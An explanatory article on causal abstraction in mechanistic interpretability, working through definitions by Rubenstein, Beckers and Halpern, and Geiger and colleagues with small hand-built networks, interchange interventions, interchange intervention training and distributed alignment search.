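# Which behaviors of a neural network survive its high-level causal abstraction

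## What is a causal abstraction of a neural network?

A causal abstraction of a neural network is a smaller causal model, often a short algorithm, that describes how the network works. Each variable in the smaller model stands for a group of the network's internal values, or for a direction in the space of those values. Changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out, use causal abstraction to define when an algorithm correctly explains a network.

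Anyone with a neural network's weights can inspect every part of it. In an introduction to causal abstraction, the Stanford AI Lab notes that a network is a closed, deterministic system whose operations one can follow step by step. But following the steps doesn't answer the questions people have, such as whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Those questions call for a description in larger units. Such a description leaves out almost everything about the network, so it matters which facts someone could still learn from it.

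### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. The model also has a directed graph, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines Y as directly influencing X if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value that X's mechanism returns. When the arrows never form a loop, the model can be run like a program, starting with the variables that have no incoming arrows and computing the rest in order.

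An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, replacing the mechanism that normally determines it, and recomputes everything downstream. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Taking out a bulb is an intervention that keeps that bulb off, whatever would normally have turned it on. The light in the room still follows its usual rule, which is that there is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. Everything upstream also stays the same, so taking out a bulb doesn't move the switch.

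A neural network already fits this description. Its variables are its inputs, its outputs and its activations (the numbers its units compute along the way). The mechanism of an activation is typically a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, followed by a simple nonlinear function. Described this way, the network is the low-level model, and the smaller model a researcher proposes to explain it is the high-level model. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that causal inference in most sciences struggles with variables that can't be observed, whereas in a network researchers can read every variable and set any of them to any value.

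### A network that compares two pairs

A task from psychology is a convenient small example. Given four symbols a, b, c and d, the task is to decide whether (a equals b) equals (c equals d). The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and researchers have used it to study abstract thought in infants and animals because it involves a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees can do the task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

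The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and compares the two results. As a causal model it has seven variables: the four inputs a, b, c and d; $E_1$, which is 1 if a equals b and 0 otherwise; $E_2$, which does the same for c and d; and the answer, which is yes if $E_1 = E_2$.

Geiger and colleagues also built a thirteen-variable network by hand that does the task. Write ReLU(n) for the larger of n and 0, and let the inputs be 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four units:

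$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c)$$

If a and b are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, and if they differ, exactly one of the two is positive. The units $h_3$ and $h_4$ do the same job for c and d. Four more units and an output follow:

$$k_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)\big), \quad k_2 = \text{ReLU}\big((h_3+h_4)-(h_1+h_2)\big)$$

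$$k_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2), \quad k_4 = \text{ReLU}(h_3+h_4)$$

$$y = \text{ReLU}(k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4)$$

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. The alignment specifies which parts of the network correspond to each high-level variable. It pairs $E_1$ with the units $h_1$ and $h_2$, $E_2$ with $h_3$ and $h_4$, and the answer with y. An equality variable is 1 when its two units are equal. The four k units are unmapped variables because no high-level variable is paired with them.

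| Input (a, b, c, d) | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | y | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the high-level model has $E_2 = 0$ and answers no. Intervening to set $E_2$ to 1 changes its answer to yes. The matching intervention on the network sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 0 and leaves the input unchanged. All four k units then drop to 0, y drops from 0.01 to 0, and the network's output also changes from no to yes. The two models therefore give the same answer in a state that this input would never produce by itself.

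The variables are harder to find in networks that learn the task from examples than in this one. Geiger and colleagues report that no separate groups of neurons in a trained network corresponded to $E_1$ and $E_2$, but that both variables appeared once they rotated the space of activations.

### Three kinds of causal question

Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. This scheme is also known as the "Ladder of Causation" (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020, *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*). Questions of association are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what happens if someone acts, for example by doubling the price.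 Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in the same case had one variable been different, such as what Joe, who had two years of college and earns a certain salary, would earn if he had finished.

Pearl's central point is that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse doesn't hold. Records of past sales can't show what doubling the price would do, and experiments on groups of people can't show what would have happened to Joe.

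The equality network shows how far apart the levels can be. Let each input be an independent fair coin toss.

- **Association.** Among the runs where $E_2$ happens to be 1, half the answers are yes. Among the runs where it happens to be 0, half are yes as well, so observing $E_2$ tells you nothing about the answer.
- **Intervention.** Force $E_2$ to 1 on every run and half the answers are yes. Force it to 0 and half are still yes. Averaged over inputs, the intervention has no effect at all.
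- **Counterfactual.** Take any single run, keep its inputs, and flip $E_2$. The answer flips too, every time.

Someone who had only the averages would conclude that $E_2$ is irrelevant, even though it is decisive in every case. Studies of people usually stop at averages because, as Pearl says, nobody can re-run an experiment on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have done without it. You can do almost exactly that with a network by giving it the same input, changing one group of activations, and letting the rest of the computation run. Tests of causal abstraction work case by case in this way, usually with replacement activations taken from a run on another input.

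### Faithful and plausible explanations

Another explanation of the same network, an incorrect one, is that it compares a with c, compares b with d, and then checks whether the two results agree. This algorithm gives the right answer for all sixteen inputs of 0s and 1s, but in the network $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend only on a and b, and no unit in the first layer compares a with c. The algorithm and the network can also give different answers when a third symbol, 2, is allowed. For the input 0, 1, 0, 2, a differs from b and c differs from d, so the correct answer is yes, and the network outputs yes. The algorithm finds that a equals c but b doesn't equal d, so it returns no.

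Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard vocabulary for this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They think it is dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. The worst case may be that the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, and the judge takes it to be the system's real reasoning.

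Whether an explanation helps people is a poor test of whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its predictions. Asking people to judge faithfulness directly doesn't work either, since anyone who could do it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

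Matching outputs is a better test, but it assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations relied on this assumption. The two ways of pairing up a, b, c and d are a counterexample, at least when the inputs are limited to 0 and 1. Causal abstraction therefore requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and it checks those steps by intervening on them.

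Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They prefer a graded notion, under which an explanation can be faithful enough for a given use. Applying a graded notion, though, requires deciding what an explanation has to get right to count as faithful enough.

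### Where the idea came from

The idea that one system can have several correct descriptions is much older than deep learning. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses to compute that function, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Causal abstraction can be read as a theory of how the algorithm must relate to the machinery.

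The mathematics came from research on weather, brains and economies. In 2015 and 2016, Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona developed ways to cluster many fine-grained variables into a few coarse ones while preserving the causal relations. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a case where such clustering went wrong. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore isn't one intervention with one effect, since a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can produce the same total but opposite results. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed that two models describe the same system at different levels when their predictions about the effects of interventions match, and they called such a match an exact transformation.

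Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this definition is too permissive. An exact transformation compares probability distributions, and some choices of distribution can make models that differ in important ways look the same. For example, the fair coins above make an equality variable seem to have no effect, even though it determines the answer. Beckers and Halpern also worried that the definition allows a separate, freely chosen translation between the two models' interventions, which can hide differences too. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. The strictest, constructive abstraction, gives each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, and they expected it to be the most useful in practice.

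Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in 2021. They write down a causal model that might explain the network, search for activations that could correspond to each variable, and then test the match by intervening on those activations. They tried this on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". One network, based on the language model BERT, got 88% of the hard test cases right, and its internals partly matched a tree-shaped model of the logic. The other, an older design called an LSTM, got 46% right and showed no such structure. This is decent evidence that the method can distinguish between networks, but the match with BERT was only partial, so it is unclear how much one can infer about BERT from the tree.

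*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) states that there is still no unified formalism and no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022), a review, shows that some definitions even allow an abstraction to drop or reverse causal arrows. Lorenz and Tull propose defining an abstraction relative to a chosen set of queries on which the two models must agree. If they are right, calling something "a causal abstraction" is not very informative without specifying which queries it covers.

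### What it means for a property to survive

A property survives abstraction when a claim that is true of the high-level model is also true of the network under the alignment. For example, setting $E_2$ to 1 on the input 1, 1, 0, 1 changes the algorithm's answer to yes. This property survives because the alignment translates it into a true claim about $h_3$, $h_4$ and y.

The requirement runs only from the small model to the large one. Plenty is true of the network that the algorithm can't express. When a and b differ, for instance, $h_1$ and $h_2$ show which of them is larger, and $E_1$ doesn't. Losing such details is the purpose of an abstraction. The trouble starts when someone reads a fact off the algorithm and the network doesn't bear it out, and that could happen with any of these properties:

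- **Input-output behavior:** the network gives the answers that the algorithm gives.
- **Responses to intervention:** setting the units behind $E_2$ has the effect on the network that setting $E_2$ has on the algorithm.
- **Conditional dependencies:** in the algorithm, once you know $E_1$ and $E_2$, the four inputs tell you nothing more about the answer. The same may or may not hold for the activations that stand for them.
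- **Counterfactuals:** what the algorithm implies would have happened in a particular case is what would have happened in the network.
- **Behavior on new inputs:** a match that researchers established on one set of inputs, such as 0 and 1, still holds when a 2 turns up.
- **Goal-directedness:** if the high-level model describes an agent that picks its actions in order to reach a goal, the network pursues that goal too.

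## What does an exact abstraction preserve, and what does it discard?

An abstraction is exact when the network and the algorithm agree after every intervention the alignment covers. Graded versions measure how far a real network falls short of this. Exactness is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because definitions differ in which interventions they cover.

### Two routes to the same state

Geiger and colleagues write the condition as one equation. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the low-level model and $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, it is:

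$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here i is an intervention on the network, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that intervention in place. Solve runs a model and returns the value of every variable in it. The function τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The function ω (omega) translates interventions, for example turning "set $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 0" into "set $E_2$ to 1". On the left side, you intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, you translate the intervention, then run the algorithm with it. Both sides must give the same state for every i that ω translates.

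For that intervention on the equality network, with the input 1, 1, 0, 1, both routes end with $E_1 = 1$, $E_2 = 1$ and the answer yes. Giving a model an input is also an intervention, because it sets the input variables. An exact abstraction that covers all inputs therefore preserves input-output behavior, along with the value of each high-level variable between input and output.

Rubenstein and colleagues, who proposed the original version for probabilistic models, put two requirements on ω. Every intervention on the high-level model must have at least one counterpart in the low-level model, or else the high-level model would describe actions that nobody could carry out. The translation must also preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. Suppose $X_1$ equals 1 unless you intervene on it, and a high-level variable stands for the sum $X_1 + X_2$. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes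 the sum 1, and setting $X_1$ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second low-level change adds to the first, but at the high level you'd have to undo "sum = 1" to get "sum = 0". Rubenstein and colleagues don't accept this translation, because the low-level interventions can be combined and their high-level counterparts can't.

### The loopholes that Beckers and Halpern closed

An exact transformation in the original sense compares probability distributions, and Beckers and Halpern show that two models with nothing in common can be exact transformations of each other. In their example, each model has a single fixed input, no interventions are allowed, and τ maps every state of one model to the only state that occurs in the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a less extreme case, in which the transformation stays exact even after the high-level model loses a causal link. Shuffling translated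 values that are equally probable also leaves it exact.

A **uniform transformation** closes this loophole by requiring a match for every distribution over the low-level model's inputs, not just a convenient one. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to requiring a way to translate each individual input so that the two routes agree on it.

The translation of interventions is still a free choice, though. Suppose that in one model $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and the only allowed interventions set $X_1$. In a second model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are causally unrelated, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. If ω pairs up these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although $X_1$ causes $X_2$ only in the first.

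Beckers and Halpern's next definition, **τ-abstraction**, removes this freedom by deriving ω from τ. You translate every low-level state compatible with an intervention. If the results are exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise, there is no counterpart. The definition also requires τ to reach every high-level state. Without this requirement, the high-level model could contain a switch that is on in every translated state, and its behavior with the switch off could be anything. For a neural network, the high-level algorithm could then have a branch that no pattern of activations represents.

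A modeler can still choose which interventions to allow and leave out the awkward ones. A **strong abstraction** removes that choice. Every possible high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and the equation must hold for every low-level intervention that the rule can translate. This requirement excludes some sensible models. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, where one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and no intervention can set one count while leaving the other unrestricted.

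Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples describes a falling object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. If you set only the mass, every combination of energies is still possible for some velocity and height, so the rule translates "set the mass to 2" as "do nothing". But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles its kinetic energy, so the equation fails. Beckers and Halpern still think the energy model is useful, and they make it a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three low-level variables at once.

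A **constructive abstraction** is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. The two pixel counts couldn't both be variables in one, since they share a quarter of the grid. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Wentworth doubts this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. His first counterexample, a fluid made of particles, turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. In his second, the low-level model shuffles a set of variables according to a permutation, which is itself a variable, and the high-level model puts them back in order. Every unshuffled variable then depends on the permutation, so the groups overlap. This counterexample looks promising to me, but Wentworth hadn't ruled out that some other translation between the same two models would be constructive.

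The energy problem also arises in neural networks. An intervention on an unmapped variable, such as $k_1$ in the equality network, leaves every high-level state possible, so it translates to "do nothing" under the rule even if it changes the output. Lorenz and Tull avoid this by defining constructive abstraction only over interventions that set whole groups. The rest of this section uses their version because few explanations of a network would satisfy the literal rule.

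### What dropping and merging discard

Geiger and colleagues prove that you can reproduce the result of any alignment by dropping some variables, then merging variables into groups, then merging the values of each group.

**Dropping a variable** moves its computation into the formulas of the variables that depend on it. If $k_1$ is removed from the equality network, the formula for y has to compute $k_1$'s contribution directly from the h units. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the remaining variables behave as before if the dropped variable influences nothing else, or if no allowed intervention sets it (provided the arrows form no loops). Dropping the variable discards information about what would happen if someone did set it.

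**Merging variables** replaces a group of variables with one variable that lists all their values. This preserves every value, but the high-level model can no longer represent how members of the group influence each other, or what happens if you change one member and leave the rest alone.

**Merging values** treats different states of a group as the same state, and it provides most of the simplification. In a voting example from Beckers and Halpern, two advertisements influence 99 voters, whose votes add up to a total. The high-level model has three groups of 33 voters. Combining the 33 votes in a group into one variable gives it $2^{33}$ possible values, about 8.6 billion. Merging those values by the number of yes votes leaves 34. This doesn't change the total, which depends only on how many people in each group voted yes, not on who they were.

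Averages are another common way to merge values. Suppose n units $w_j$ feed m units $z_i$ through a purely linear layer, with $A_{ij}$ as the weight from $w_j$ to $z_i$. Write $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{z}$ for the two averages. If every w unit's outgoing weights add up to the same number a, then

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_i A_{ij}\Big)w_j = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar{w}$$

and the average of one layer fully determines the average of the next. If one unit's outgoing weights add up to 3 and another's to 1, this breaks down, because moving activation from one unit to the other changes $\bar{z}$ without changing $\bar{w}$. Total cholesterol was a bad variable for the same reason.

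In philosophy, a cause is called proportional to its effect when it is as specific as the effect requires and no more. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Stephen Yablo introduced this notion in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo prefers to say that she pecked because it was red, since "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would not have pecked at another shade of red.

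Yablo also makes a stronger claim, that the scarlet color did not cause the pecking in this case. Causal abstraction doesn't require this claim. A low-level model that lists every shade is still correct, because setting the target to scarlet does make Sophie peck. The high-level model merges all the reds into one value and all other colors into another, and it loses no information about whether Sophie pecks. The same merge would be a mistake for a pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet. So whether a merge is safe depends on the variable's downstream effects and can't be judged from the variable alone.

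Two low-level values can share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They note that people generally assume it holds, although it is hard to verify without knowing the true low-level model. We know a neural network's low-level model completely, so we can check whether the condition holds.

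### A network that returns the larger number

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units and an output z:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$$

At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is positive, and they add up to the gap between the two numbers. The output is therefore (sum + gap)/2, which is always the larger number. For 3 and 9, it is (12 + 6)/2 = 9.

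Geiger and colleagues simplify this in three steps. They drop $h_3$, so that z reads $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly. They merge $h_1$ and $h_2$ into a pair. Then they merge the values of the pair into a single bit b, which is 1 if $x_1$ is at least $x_2$ and 0 otherwise. (They print the rule for b as "$h_1$ is at least 0", but a ReLU is never negative, so that bit would always be 1. The rule they need is "$h_2$ equals 0".) The resulting algorithm compares the numbers and picks one:

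$$z = b\,x_1 + (1-b)\,x_2$$

The algorithm and the network give the same output on every input, and you can always read the correct value of b from the hidden units. Geiger and colleagues state that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

It isn't one, and a single interchange intervention is enough to show it. That means running the network on one input, the base, while giving some of its activations the values they take on another input, the source. Let the base be (3, 9) and the source (3, 5), and transfer $h_1$ and $h_2$:

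| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Network's output | b | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 9) | 0, 6, 12 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Source (3, 5) | 0, 2, 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Base, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | 0, 2, 12 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

The transfer does nothing in the algorithm, because b is 0 in both runs. In the network, it shrinks the gap from 6 to 2, so the output becomes (0 + 2 + 12)/2 = 7, which is neither of the numbers the network was supposed to choose between.

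Geiger and colleagues' definition covers this intervention, which sets $x_1$ to 3, $x_2$ to 9, $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 2. The alignment translates it as setting $x_1$ to 3, $x_2$ to 9 and b to 0. The two sides of the equation then give 7 and 9. The network also reaches the state (0, 2) without any intervention, on the input (3, 5). Lorenz and Tull define a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which tests only states that arise from actual inputs, and the algorithm does not satisfy that relation either.

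The mismatch is even worse when we flip the bit. Setting b to 1 on the base input makes the algorithm return $x_1$, which is 3. The network can't return 3 for any values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that their ReLUs could produce, because neither value can be negative and $h_3$ is 12, so the output is at least 6. The algorithm implies that the network would return the smaller number if it got the comparison wrong, which is false whenever the numbers differ.

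The fault is in the last step. A gap of 2 and a gap of 6 have different effects on the output, so merging them breaks the abstract invariance condition. There is a different merge that works. Keep $d = h_1 + h_2$, the size of the gap, and let the algorithm compute

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(d + x_1 + x_2)$$

With d taken from the source, this gives half of 2 + 12, or 7, as the network does. It agrees with the network for any values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and the pair, because the output depends on the pair only through its sum. The bit b records only which number is larger, whereas d records only the size of the gap between them. The network finds the larger number by adding half the gap to the average, whereas a person asked how to do this would probably describe comparing the two numbers and picking one.

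Just before this example, Geiger and colleagues warn that merging can go wrong. In the model they describe, X is 0 or 1 and Y equals X + 2. Merging both values of X into one leaves Y undetermined, so the simplified model isn't an abstraction of the original. They leave it to future work to determine when the three operations are guaranteed to produce an abstraction. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem that every alignment splits into these operations, because the theorem is about how to build an alignment, not whether the result matches the network.

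Xia and Bareinboim propose a different repair, which keeps the coarse variable. They treat the high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones it could stand for. In their example, two insurance plans are cheap. One gets claims approved 90% of the time and the other 10%, so "give the customer a cheap plan" has no single effect. One of their two insurers sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one. If the random choice follows that insurer's sales, a cheap plan gets claims approved 74% of the time. If it follows the sales of the other insurer, which sells them in the opposite ratio, the rate is 26%. This makes the high-level model consistent, but the model now describes a mixture of cases and can't be used to determine what happens to a given customer.

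### Coverage and chains

An exact abstraction is guaranteed to agree with the low-level model only under the interventions it covers. For example, comparing the inputs and picking the largest is an exact account of the maximum network if interventions can only set the inputs, but not if they can also set the hidden units. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise say that none of their own examples would stay exact if they allowed more interventions on the low-level model.

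Even the equality network has a limit of this kind. Its alignment sets $E_2$ to 1 when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are equal. If we give the network the input 1, 1, 0, 0 and set both units to 1, the algorithm still has $E_1 = E_2 = 1$ and outputs yes. But in the network, $k_2$ and $k_4$ rise to 2, and y becomes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. No input could produce that state, since c − d and d − c can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues let an alignment leave such states untranslated, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a translation for all of them. If the alignment translates only the states that inputs of 0 and 1 produce, the abstraction is exact, but it doesn't describe what the network would do in any other state.

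Exact transformations compose. If a second model is an exact transformation of the first, and a third is one of the second, then the third is also an exact transformation of the first. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for their definition, Beckers and Halpern for uniform transformations, and Lorenz and Tull for a general form that includes constructive abstraction. A researcher can therefore simplify a network in stages and check each stage separately. The full chain covers only the interventions that every stage can translate, so each added stage can reduce coverage.

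Composition also lets the theory handle variables that are spread across neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" from two inputs of 0 or 1, but first rotates the pair by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) gives hidden values of about 0.94 and −0.34, and (0, 1) gives about 0.34 and 0.94. Each hidden unit mixes both inputs, so no grouping of units can separate them, but rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers them. This rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function applied to activations before they are split into groups. Because it is invertible, it discards nothing, and Geiger and colleagues prove that every such translation is exact, provided that interventions on the rotated variables count as interventions on the network. Following the rotation with a constructive abstraction gives another exact transformation, in which a high-level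 variable can represent a direction that spans many neurons.

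## How is an abstraction tested inside a network?

There are far too many possible interventions on a real network to run them all, and many would set activations to values the network never produces. Researchers therefore usually use interchange interventions, which replace activations with their values from a run on a second input.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Suppose we want to test whether $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the equality network stand for $E_2$, which indicates whether c equals d. We take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 0, 1, 1 as the source input. We run the network on the source and record $h_3$ and $h_4$, which are both 0 because c and d match. Then we run it on the base, but hold $h_3$ and $h_4$ at 0 and let everything after them recompute. We do the same with the algorithm, recording $E_2 = 1$ on the source and then running the base with $E_2$ held at 1. Finally,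 we compare the two answers.

| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | Network's output | $E_1, E_2$ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with the swap | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) | 1, 1 | yes |

Both give yes, although neither input gives yes by itself. If $h_3$ and $h_4$ had carried only a copy of the source's answer, the result would have been no.

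One swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define this share, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), over all ordered pairs of a base b and a source s:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\,X}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{N\leftarrow N(s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big]$$

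X is the set of inputs, V is the high-level variable, and N is the group of activations that represents it. $\mathcal{L}_{N\leftarrow N(s)}(b)$ is the network's answer on input b when N is set to the values it has on input s, and $\mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer on b when V is set to the value it has on s. The bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. Large input sets have too many pairs to test them all, so in practice researchers test a sample of pairs.

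The equality network has 16 inputs, so there are 256 ordered pairs of inputs for each of $E_1$ and $E_2$. The network agrees with the algorithm on all 512 swaps, so its IIA is 100%.

The incorrect explanation, which compares a with c and b with d, fails the test. If you align its two comparisons with the same two pairs of units, its IIA is 50%, which is chance level. Take 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 1 as the source. In the algorithm, swapping in the source's result for the comparison of a with c changes "equal" to "different", so the answer becomes no. In the network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0 in both runs, so the answer stays yes after the swap.

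### A network that is right on every input and fails six swaps

The right algorithm can also fail the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built a small network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \quad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, \quad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The network returns true if o is above 0. The algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, and outputs true if both are true. The alignment pairs $h_1$ with p and $h_2$ with q.

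| p, q | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | o | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | false |

All four answers are correct. We then swap $h_1$, with 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source. The algorithm gets p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it returns true, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and returns false.

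Some swaps fail because each hidden unit also contains a little of the other input. When p and q are both 1, this adds 0.05 to each unit, and o is above 0 only when both additions are present. A swap that loses one of them leaves o at exactly 0, which counts as false, and a swap that loses both leaves it at −0.05. The four inputs give 16 ordered pairs for each variable, or 32 swaps. Three fail for $h_1$ and three for $h_2$, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. All six failures are among the eight swaps for which the algorithm returns true.

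### Training the network to match

Geiger, Wu and colleagues repaired this network with a single step of interchange intervention training. You choose the alignment in advance, perform a swap in both models, and use the algorithm's output as the network's training label. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. The error propagates back through both the base and source runs, so weights below the swapped activations get two updates.

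In the example, training on the failed swap raised the main weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and slightly changed the bias and the output weights. The same swap now gives about 0.13, and all 32 swaps agree. The network's answers on the four ordinary inputs never changed, so testing those answers could not have detected the fault or the repair.

The method also helped on a larger task, in which a network sees four handwritten digits in a grid and the top-left digit determines which of the other three to report. The test set used digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. With standard training, the network got 99.1% of the training examples right but none of the test examples, and its IIA on the test set was 20.6%. Interchange intervention training raised test accuracy to 93.9% and IIA to 94.9%. Much of the gain came from also swapping activations between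 different grid positions. Without those swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%.

Good behavior doesn't guarantee a matching structure, though. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also trained BERT on the logic task from the 2021 study, with extra examples made by swapping phrases between sentences. The model answered perfectly, but its IIA was very low. With interchange intervention training, both its accuracy and its IIA were nearly 100%. More recently, *CAuSE* (2025), which generates natural-language explanations of classifiers, used this kind of training to make one neural model copy another's internal steps as well as its outputs.

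### Searching for the right directions

If you want to explain an existing network, you can't change its weights, but you can look for a better alignment. The 2021 study had to try candidate locations one at a time. At each location, it ran all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair agreed in both directions.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this trial and error with **distributed alignment search** (DAS). DAS learns an alignment map, in this case a rotation of the activations. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable. The search then repeats these steps:

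1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
2. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. If the columns of a matrix R are the k directions, the new activations are

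$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R\,R^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

so the base takes the source's values along those directions and keeps its own along all the others.

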